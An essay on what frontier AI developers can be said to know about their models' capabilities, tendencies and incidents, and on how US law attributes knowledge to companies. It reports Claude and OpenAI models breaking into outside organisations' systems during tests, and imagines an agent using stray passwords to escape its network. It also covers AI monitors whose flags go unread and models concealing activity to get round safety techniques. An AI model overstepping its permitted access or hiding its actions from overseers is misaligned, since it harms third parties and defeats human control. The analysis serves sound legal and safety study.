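# What an AI developer can be said to know about its own model

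## What it means to know something about a model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and sell access to them. When one of these models causes harm, or looks like it might, people ask what the company knew about the model and when. Courts ask this after the harm has happened, and the answer matters because the law often treats a company more severely if it knew of the danger. Regulators ask when they check a company's reports, investors ask when they value its shares, and the public would like an answer before a model goes on sale.

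Usually only the company can say what it knows about its model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers know what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, while outsiders mostly don't. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and identified independent testing, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents as ways to reduce it. But there can also be things a developer doesn't know about its own model, and disclosure doesn't help with those.

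### How training produces behaviour nobody specified

Programmers write the instructions that make up ordinary software, so if a payroll program overpays someone, an engineer can find the line responsible and change it. A language model has no such lines because it is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand.

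In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network, which predicts each next word. An algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats the process for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or scores answers the model produces (reinforcement learning), and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The developer then tests the model, trains it further, and stops when the test results look right.

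Training produces a file of numbers. The developer can copy the file and read any entry, but this reveals very little, because what the model has learned about a given subject is spread across a great many entries. In Quanta Magazine (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the situation to growing tomatoes, where you can plant the seed, water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

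One can push the comparison too far. Sean Trott has reservations about it in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, and points out how much people do know about these systems. They know that training rewards predicting the next word from the words before it. They also know the training data for open models, and the developer of a closed model knows the data for that model. But nobody can reliably predict from those facts what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

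Part of the difficulty is that the training score only stands in for what the developer wants. Predicting the next word well overlaps with being an accurate, helpful assistant but isn't the same thing, and training adjusts the model towards the score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a silly but unusually well documented case of this.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming. Goblin mentions increased further with GPT-5.4, and another analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality setting, which accounted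 for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, so OpenAI had, in its own word, "unknowingly" rewarded the model for using them.

The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. According to OpenAI, a rewarded tic turns up more often in text the model generates, some of that text is used in later training, and the model then becomes more likely to produce the tic. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it.

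In November, OpenAI knew that the goblin habit existed and roughly how large it was. It did not learn the cause until months later, although it had designed the reward responsible and the evidence was in its own training runs. The habit was harmless, but the same mechanism could produce harmful ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, treats unsafe tendencies that "emerge without being explicitly taught" as a general hazard of frontier models, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected tendencies and abilities often come to light only after a developer has released the system.

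### Capabilities, dispositions and events

Suppose a developer sells a model that works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser and a command line. Its instructions are to stay inside the customer's test network, and in nearly every run it does. But when it cannot finish a task there and has access to a password for another system, it occasionally uses the password to finish the task outside the network.

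A claim that a developer knew something about its model can be about a capability, a disposition or an event, and each needs different proof. For example, the claim might be that the developer knew the model *could* leave the network, that it *tended to* leave when its task was blocked and it had access to a stray password, or that it *did* leave on the night of 14 March.

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts, equips and motivates it well. "The developer knew the model could break out" is true if people there had watched it do so in a test, or had watched it do other things that take the same skills. A single clear success is strong evidence of a capability. Failure is harder to interpret, since the testers may not have got the model's best work out of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, acknowledges in its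 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of what models can do. Regulators and the public care most about capabilities before release, when there is no track record. Developers sometimes act before they know whether a model has a dangerous capability. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It would be wrong to say those companies knew their models could do this.

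A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, whether or not anyone asks for it. Much of the technical literature calls this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it has the skill to find it.

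They also give the distinction a mathematical form. The usual model of a capability, which comes from the theory of exam scores, makes the chance of success on a task

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition the authors multiply two such curves together:

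P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the resulting hill-shaped curve so that it peaks at 1. Their question about risk, for example, offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a timid chooser goes wrong by taking the first and a reckless one by taking the third.

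The agent in the test network poses a similar problem. Nobody would buy it if it gave up at the first error message, but if it is too persistent, it goes looking for passwords. How much persistence is too much depends on the task, so a statement about a disposition has to name the situation it covers. "The developer knew the model tended to break out" is true only if the developer had grounds to believe that certain conditions bring on the behaviour, that it happens at an appreciable rate under those conditions, and that the same would hold in real use. One escape might be a fluke, and ten thousand runs without an escape show little about the tendency if none of them contained a blocked task and a password.

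A developer also cannot infer a model's dispositions from its capability scores. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability, as ranked by users voting between answers, with their scores on a test of unsafe tendencies, and found a correlation between ability and safety of only about 0.10. This result compares models on only one benchmark, and a general ranking is a crude measure of any particular skill. But it suggests that a company that has measured its model's ability still has to do most of the work of learning how the model tends to behave. Courts take an interest in dispositions after harm, because a known tendency makes the harm look foreseeable. Investors also have reason to care, because a tendency can cause the same accident for many customers at once.

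Events are simpler to know about. "The developer knew the model left the network on 14 March" is true if someone whose awareness counts as the company's had learned of it, whether from a log, a colleague or a complaint from the owner of the other system. Knowing this requires no statistics or theory of why the model did it. Courts want to establish events after harm, as do regulators where the law requires companies to report incidents. An event also proves that the model was capable of what it did, at least with the tools it had at the time, but it is much weaker evidence of a disposition to do it.

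### What a developer has to go on

A developer's evidence about its model comes from tests of what the model can do and how it behaves, readings of its internal activity, and logs of what it has done in training, testing and use. The developer also has warnings from staff and its own estimates, in words or numbers, of how likely various harms are.

A test of what a model can do or how it behaves is called an evaluation. Some evaluations are sets of questions that a computer marks. In others, evaluators observe an agent in a simulated computer network, human experts try to break the model's safeguards, or evaluators compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to try to determine what the model represents and computes. Evaluation differs from interpretability roughly as behavioural psychology differs from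 neuroscience. Interpretability methods so far rely on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly.

Developers publish much of this in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its test results and safety measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers the model's abilities, reports tests of its safeguards and honesty, and assesses its conduct at length, including its capacity for sabotage and whether it recognises when it is being tested.

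### Holding, being aware, being able to find out, judging probable

When the agent left the network on the night of 14 March, the developer's servers recorded every command, so the developer *holds* the information. If nobody has opened the logs, the developer's staff are not *aware* of the escape. The developer is still *able to find out*, because an engineer who searched the logs for connections to outside addresses would see the escape within the hour. If the safety team had written in January, without having seen any such log, that an escape of this kind would probably happen sooner or later, then the developer had also *judged it probable*.

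In everyday speech, all four can be called knowing, but it is easy to have one without the others. An engineer may have watched the escape live and then deleted the log, so the engineer is aware of it but no record remains. A company may think a behaviour is likely but have no practical way to check, because the conditions that trigger it have never come up in a test. The law has its own terms for some of these states and its own rules on which count as knowledge.

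Something similar to the 14 March case happened in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, which a configuration error had left connected to the open internet. Anthropic found this by reviewing 141,006 stored test runs. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic already had the records of all three incidents before the review began.

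The search also missed a fourth incident because it skipped a set of runs that had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the incident in August, when they came across these runs while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The transcript therefore already existed when that model's system card came out in February, but Anthropic, by its own account, did not identify what the transcript contained until about six months later.

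Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found only the same four serious incidents. A developer's ability to find out is evidently a matter of degree, and depends on how many records there are, how good the search is, and whether anyone has thought of the right thing to search for.

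Judging something probable is different, because a developer can do it for behaviour it has never seen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates "known" misalignment (bad conduct the company has already found in its models) from "unknown" misalignment, and rates the unknown kind. The report calls severe, pervasive misalignment that has so far escaped notice "very unlikely". The company rates the expected harm as low for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as with the agent and the stray password. It lists among the limitations of its assessment that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

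Anthropic gave investors a version of the same judgment in the share prospectus it made public in October 2026. The company warned that misaligned behaviour inside it could result in models "operating outside of our intended controls", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

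## What the law counts as a company's knowledge

Under American law, what must be proved about a company's state of mind depends on the statute or the kind of lawsuit, and evidence that satisfies one standard may fall well short of another. The main standards, roughly from hardest to easiest to prove, are actual knowledge, wilful blindness, awareness of a high probability, recklessness, constructive knowledge, and failure to make reasonable efforts to find out. Securities law and the new statutes on frontier AI use standards from this list.

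Proof that meets a higher standard usually meets the lower ones too. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for criminal statutes, an offence that requires only negligence also covers people who acted recklessly or knowingly. Judges developed most of these standards in cases about banks, deep fryers, pensions and asbestos, so anyone who applies them to an AI model has to argue by analogy.

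### Actual knowledge

Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012. In 2015 he sued the managers of his retirement plans for putting too much of the money into hedge funds and similar assets. Under federal law, he had six years from the alleged breach to sue, but only three from the date he had "actual knowledge" of it. The managers had emailed him about the investments more than three years before he sued. Their records showed that he had repeatedly visited the website that held the details, but he testified that he didn't remember reading them.

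In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Sulyma, holding that someone who isn't aware of a fact has no actual knowledge of it "however close at hand the fact might be". The managers had argued that Sulyma "had" the knowledge once he held the documents. The Court answered that this would extend actual knowledge to what he could have learned with reasonable effort, which is a different standard.

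So a plaintiff who must prove actual knowledge has to show that a particular person became aware of the fact in question. The Court allows this to be inferred from circumstantial evidence, so a confession isn't necessary. If an AI developer's access records show that an engineer opened the log of the 14 March escape and searched it for outside addresses, a jury could infer that the engineer learned of the escape. Proof only that the log was on the server would not be enough. The analogy is limited because *Sulyma* concerned a plaintiff's knowledge, under a statute that contained the word "actual".

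### Awareness of a high probability

Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, when an offence requires knowledge that a fact exists, a person has that knowledge if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. This matters for AI developers because people who work on AI models are rarely certain how a model will behave, and a standard that required certainty would excuse nearly all of them. Some states have enacted versions of the rule. New Jersey's criminal code, in the *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), includes awareness of a high probability in its definition of acting knowingly.

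The prosecution must prove what the person thought, including how likely the fact seemed to them. The Code gives no percentage for a "high" probability. The exception for sincere disbelief protects anyone who really believed the fact was false, even if that belief was wrong and unreasonable.

Section 2.02(7) applies to facts that already exist. For the results of someone's conduct, the Code requires awareness that the result is "practically certain", which is a higher standard. An AI agent's tendency to use stray passwords is an existing fact, so a developer who thought the tendency very likely could count as knowing of it. A customer's future loss is a result, so a developer who released the agent believing there was a 60% chance of such a loss would not have caused it knowingly in the Code's sense, though the developer may well have been reckless.

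### Wilful blindness

In the 1990s the appliance company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a manufacturer in Hong Kong, to supply it with deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by a competitor, SEB, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The attorney failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

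SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe an SEB patent. The claim required knowledge, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued Sunbeam. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court still ruled for SEB, eight to one, holding that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

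Pentalpha had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was an innovation with growing sales, so a jury could infer that it expected to find a patent. Its copying of a model sold overseas was evidence of avoidance, because its chief executive, John Sham, a named inventor on many US patents, knew that overseas models usually carry no US patent markings. So was Sham's decision not to tell the attorney about the copying.

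Courts have given two reasons for treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The first is that people who shield themselves from the truth are as much to blame as people who know it. The second is that anyone who knows enough to avoid the proof more or less knows the fact already. As early as 1882, an American trial judge told a jury that nobody can choose to ignore every source of information and then plead ignorance.

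In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" that a patent existed, because a known risk can be much smaller than a high probability and indifference involves no active effort to avoid knowing. Under the Supreme Court's test, a developer that strongly suspects its agent uses stray passwords, and removes every password from the test network to avoid finding out, is probably wilfully blind, but one that never thinks of testing for this is not.

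A developer that strongly suspects a problem with its model but doesn't look for it is a harder case. Some of the appeals court rulings listed in the Court's opinion use wording that is more favorable to plaintiffs. The Eighth Circuit, for instance, had called ignorance deliberate when a defendant had facts indicating that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". Under that wording, a decision never to schedule a test might count as deliberate ignorance. In practice, a plaintiff would want evidence of why the developer made the decision, such as a message saying that the company would be better off without the result.

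This makes wilful blindness harder to prove than under the *Model Penal Code*'s rule, which doesn't require avoidance. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected to using the doctrine at all. In passages that IPBiz's *J. Kennedy a minority of one in Global-Tech decision* (2011) quotes, he pointed out that someone can think an act very probably infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. He also accused the majority of assuming that knowledge requires certainty, when the law "often permits probabilistic judgments to count as knowledge". If he was right about that, a developer that is confident of a danger on good evidence may count as knowing of it, in which case a plaintiff needn't show that the developer avoided anything.

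*Global-Tech* was a patent case, and it is uncertain how far it applies outside patent law. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) that it could set the standard for all federal criminal cases that turn on knowledge. In *Sulyma*, the Court left defendants free to argue that wilful blindness proves actual knowledge under pension law too.

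### Recklessness

A reckless person knows of a risk and takes it anyway. The *Model Penal Code* requires that the risk be substantial and unjustifiable, that the person consciously disregard it, and that doing so be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove awareness of the risk, which is much less than awareness of a high probability. Under the Code, recklessness is also enough for any offence that doesn't specify a state of mind.

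Frontier developers publish long assessments of what could go wrong with their models, so it is often easy to prove that they were aware of some risk. The dispute is then about how specific that awareness was. A company that warns investors that its models may escape its control is aware of a broad class of dangers, but nobody there may have thought about what a particular agent might do with stray passwords. The developer can also argue that it didn't disregard the risk, because it ran tests and added safeguards, or that the benefits of release justified the risk.

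### Constructive knowledge

Unlike the standards so far, constructive knowledge doesn't require evidence of what somebody thought. As the Supreme Court explained in *Sulyma*, the law sometimes treats people as knowing what they would have learned if they had been reasonably diligent. The usual phrase is "knew or should have known". A plaintiff must prove that the fact could be discovered and that someone taking reasonable care would have discovered it in time.

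The date from which the law treats a company as knowing something can matter a lot. *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010) was about the deadline for suing over securities fraud. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court held that the period for suing began when the plaintiff discovered the facts or when a reasonably diligent plaintiff would have, whichever came first. Suspicious signs were relevant only for deciding when a diligent plaintiff would have begun to investigate. By analogy, a customer's complaint about an AI agent would give the developer a reason to search, but the developer would have constructive knowledge of an escape only from when a competent search would have found it. That might be an hour later if the search covered a single log, or months later if it covered hundreds of millions of transcripts.

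How much a company should have known also depends on what kind of company it is. The leading authority is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Borel had installed insulation containing asbestos from the late 1930s until 1968, and his doctors diagnosed asbestosis in 1969. The manufacturers argued that the danger of inhaling asbestos wasn't foreseeable until about 1968. But one expert witness testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects on people had appeared before 1935, and the manufacturers' own expert agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s.

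The court held that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert". At a minimum, it has to keep up with scientific discoveries in its field. The law presumes it knows of them, so a manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that nobody in the company had read the articles. A manufacturer must also test its own product, and none of the defendants had tested how theirs affected insulation workers. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's supreme court similarly held that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of a danger only if it had actual or constructive knowledge of it, and so allowed evidence of what science could have revealed at the time.

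If courts treat AI developers the same way, the law will presume that they know the published research on how models misbehave. That seems a light burden for companies whose staff write much of it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets the standard a little lower. Every AI modeller would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and couldn't plead ignorance of a common technique, but wouldn't have to incorporate cutting-edge research that isn't yet well established in practice. This may be consistent with *Borel*, because a court could presume that a developer had read a new paper describing a danger without expecting it to have adopted the paper's experimental method for detecting that danger.

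Choi also considers the more lenient rule that courts apply to doctors. When doctors disagree about good practice, one who follows a recognised minority school has taken due care. Choi thinks this rule is arguably a better fit for AI while methods are changing so quickly. One drawback is that only a few companies build frontier models, so the customs of the field would largely be whatever those companies had chosen to do.

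Choi argues that the exact manner of injury doesn't matter if its general nature was foreseeable, so a model's unpredictability doesn't excuse a company that released it without proper controls. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, but the developer arguably could have. They also think public warnings about misuse, from experts and the companies themselves, will help plaintiffs show that misuse was foreseeable.

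They are cautious about how courts would rule, though. In 2024 they found little if any case law on the liability of companies developing general-purpose frontier models, and they call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable" concept. Courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay for it seems unfair.

### Reasonable efforts

A duty to make reasonable efforts, or a reasonable inquiry, concerns what the company did. Two developers might be equally unaware that their agents use stray passwords, though one spent three months testing its agent with outside experts and the other ran a standard set of questions over a weekend. Neither has actual knowledge, but the second is much more likely to have broken a duty of inquiry.

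How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the stakes. *Borel* held that a manufacturer must research its product in proportion to the dangers, can't wait for others to warn of them, and bears the burden of showing that it has done enough. Industry practice is stronger evidence against a company than for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following the standards doesn't prove that a company took enough care, because, as Choi notes, an entire industry can lag behind acceptable precautions.

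A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the developer's inquiry was careless, that someone was injured, and that the injury would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. The last of these can be difficult to prove with AI models, because a developer may be able to argue that even a thorough test would have missed the behaviour that caused the injury.

### Whose knowledge is the company's

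A company has no mind, so courts have to decide whose awareness counts as the company's. Under the basic American rule, they attribute to a company whatever its employees learn within the scope of their employment, regardless of seniority. Much of the evidence in *Global-Tech* concerned the chief executive, but if a junior tester watches an agent break out of its network, the company knows about it too.

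In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit went further. Banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, gave a single teller at one branch several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. Wilfully failing to file the reports was a crime, and wilfulness required knowledge of the reporting rule.

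The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict it for poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and "the aggregate of those components constitutes the corporation's knowledge". It quoted an earlier ruling that a company can't plead innocence by arguing that each employee had only part of the information and so couldn't understand what it all meant.

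This is the collective knowledge doctrine. The case supports it less than the court's language suggests, because the prosecution hardly needed to combine what different employees knew. A former teller testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable and had learned this from a head teller, Patricia Murphy. She also testified that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". A memo to all branch managers and head tellers had explained the rule on multiple transactions.

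The court also treated knowledge and wilfulness separately. The jury could add together what different employees knew, but it could find that the bank had acted wilfully only if an employee had wilfully failed to file or the bank as a whole had shown "flagrant organizational indifference." The judge told jurors to assess indifference by considering whether the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked that they complied, and responded to the information it received.

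Other courts have refused to find that a company had a culpable state of mind by combining the knowledge of employees who were each innocent. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected a collective knowledge instruction in a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The court reasoned that adding up what employees separately knew would make companies liable for a loose kind of constructive knowledge that the statute didn't cover. In the same year, Massachusetts' highest court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* that prosecutors could not convict a nursing-home company of involuntary manslaughter by combining the conduct and knowledge of several employees when none of them was individually guilty. Whether a company is treated as knowing what its employees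 separately know therefore depends on the court and on the state of mind the law requires.

### Two engineers and a missing conversation

Suppose that in January a tester at the AI developer watches the agent get stuck on a task in a sealed test network, find a password in an old file and try it on a machine that doesn't exist. The tester records this as a curiosity. In February a network engineer in another department learns that the customer version will have open internet access. Nobody connects the two facts. On 14 March the agent gets stuck at a customer's office, finds a password and uses it to enter another company's server, and that company sues.

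The developer had actual knowledge of the odd result and of the plan for internet access, because an employee learned of each at work. But the server's owner wants to prove that the developer knew the agent might break into outside systems, and no employee had thought of that. Under *Bank of New England*, the owner would argue that the developer knew both facts and can't defend itself by saying that nobody saw what they meant together.

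The developer can reasonably reply that its case differs from the trial judge's example. The imaginary bank employees each knew part of a rule, and the parts make up the rule without any further thought. An odd test result and a plan for internet access amount to knowledge of a danger only if someone draws an inference from them, and here the inference was weak, because a single attempt in a test is little evidence of a tendency. A court would have to attribute to the company reasoning that none of its employees had done. A court that followed the D.C. Circuit would probably not combine the two facts at all.

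Awareness of a high probability is no easier to prove. The tester may have thought the agent would very likely try the same thing again, and that could count as knowing of the tendency under the *Model Penal Code*'s rule. But the rule makes an exception for disbelief, so if the tester sincerely believed the agent would only ever run in sealed networks, the tester would not count as knowing of the danger to outsiders. The network engineer had no opinion on the matter.

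Nobody was wilfully blind either, because nobody suspected a problem or tried to avoid finding one. That would change if a manager who expected trouble had told the testers not to share odd results with the people planning the release. The facts would then resemble *Global-Tech*, in which Sham knew that Pentalpha had copied SEB's fryer and deliberately kept this from the attorney who was searching for patents.

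Recklessness requires that at least one person saw the risk. If the tester's note had read "sort this out before it ever goes online", and the tester had then watched the launch go ahead without raising it again, the owner would have a case. Without such a note, the owner might borrow the idea of flagrant organisational indifference from *Bank of New England*. One lost note wouldn't be enough to show that, but months of staff complaints that nobody read test reports before a launch might be.

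The owner's best argument is that the developer had constructive knowledge. This depends on whether a reasonably careful developer would have connected the two facts before 14 March. The owner can easily argue that anyone about to give an agent internet access should first ask the testers whether it has ever tried to access anything it shouldn't. The developer would reply that testers record thousands of oddities and that this one stands out only in hindsight. The date matters under *Borel*. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and after that a developer would find it hard to argue that an expert in the field couldn't have seen what the tester's note meant.

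Under a duty of reasonable efforts, the court would look at the developer's procedures. If a release review brought test results and network plans together, and reviewers overlooked the note despite taking proper care, the developer might have met its duty without learning of the danger. If there was no such review, the fact that the two engineers never talked is itself evidence that the developer didn't make reasonable efforts.

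### Alarms that no human reads

Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, since no staff could read all the transcripts. Suppose that on 14 March a monitor reads the agent's commands as they happen, labels the run "probable unauthorised access" and puts it in a queue. Nobody opens the queue for six weeks. Whether the developer knew of the break-in on 14 March is unsettled.

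*Sulyma* suggests that the company did not have actual knowledge. The flag was available, like Sulyma's emails, but no person was aware of its contents. The law usually attributes knowledge to a company through its employees, which doesn't obviously help here because an AI model isn't an employee. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes AI under current law as property, without legal personhood or duties of its own. It also cites earlier scholarship on how difficult it is to attribute an artificial agent's knowledge to the person it acts for.

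On the other hand, if a human analyst had read the same transcript and written the same label, the developer would have known of the break-in that day, even if the analyst had told nobody. It would be odd if a company could know less about its products by replacing analysts with software. The reasoning in *Bank of New England*, that a company can't avoid knowing something by dividing the information among its employees, could extend to a company that uses software to review transcripts. But that court was describing what employees know, and a judge would have to decide whether a label in a database is knowledge or just a record that someone could have read.

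How much a flag proves also depends on how often the monitor is wrong. When Anthropic searched its stored transcripts, the initial scan flagged millions of them, but the search found only four serious incidents. Someone who read a flag from a scan like that would still have far too little evidence to conclude that a break-in was highly probable. A flag from a monitor that is right nine times in ten would be enough, and the developer could tell from its own accuracy tests which kind of monitor it had.

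The other standards are easier to apply. An unread alarm is good evidence of constructive knowledge, because a diligent company reads reliable alarms. If managers switched off the notifications because they expected bad news, the unread alarm may also be evidence of wilful blindness. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the way an AI system operates, including its safety design, as evidence about the people responsible for it. For an unread alarm, a court would ask who set the monitor's threshold, who was supposed to check the queue, and whether the company had assigned enough people to check it.

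## Frontier AI laws whose duties depend on knowledge

Whether a developer has broken the law can depend on whether it counts as knowing about an alarm that nobody has read. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI statute that gives developers a fixed time to report certain incidents. The time starts when the developer discovers the incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe that it happened. The European Union's AI Act has deadlines of the same kind. None of these laws defines when a company, as opposed to a person, has discovered or learned something.

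California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and is in force. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. An amendment of 27 March 2026 replaced its text, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects most of that law to take effect on 1 January 2027 too, with some duties starting later.

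These laws might not survive in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York statutes could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome.

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer has to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the laws' penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

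### Foreseeable risks

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives in full, is mostly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

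"Foreseeable" is close to constructive knowledge, and it also covers fairly unlikely events. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that earlier wording of the RAISE Act would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, but the final version dropped this requirement. The laws don't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material, so two careful developers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster qualifies.

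The laws don't forbid developers from taking such a risk. Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they manage risks from using their models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

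Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any specific test. How hard a developer has to look for danger therefore depends largely on what it has promised in its framework, and a developer with a vague framework has promised less than one with a detailed framework. Outsiders can at least try to identify breaches. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework, which OpenAI disputes.

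The first version of New York's law, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, was stricter. It barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after the model was withdrawn. The amendment removed both rules. Losing the record-keeping rule may matter more in a dispute about knowledge, because the records would have helped a court work out what the developer had seen before release.

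Unlike the other two states' laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and describes any material deviations. The auditor checks compliance and internal controls, so a clean report doesn't mean the model is safe. But a developer can hardly claim not to know that it isn't following its framework once an auditor has told it so.

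Filing the required documents doesn't protect a developer from other lawsuits. SB 53 and the Illinois law both preserve duties under other laws, including the law of negligence. SB 53's opening findings state that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That finding describes the legislature's purpose and creates no duty, though a plaintiff's lawyer would probably quote it.

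### Which incidents count

The three states also share a definition of "critical safety incident", which New York's version sets out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). It covers four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
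- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

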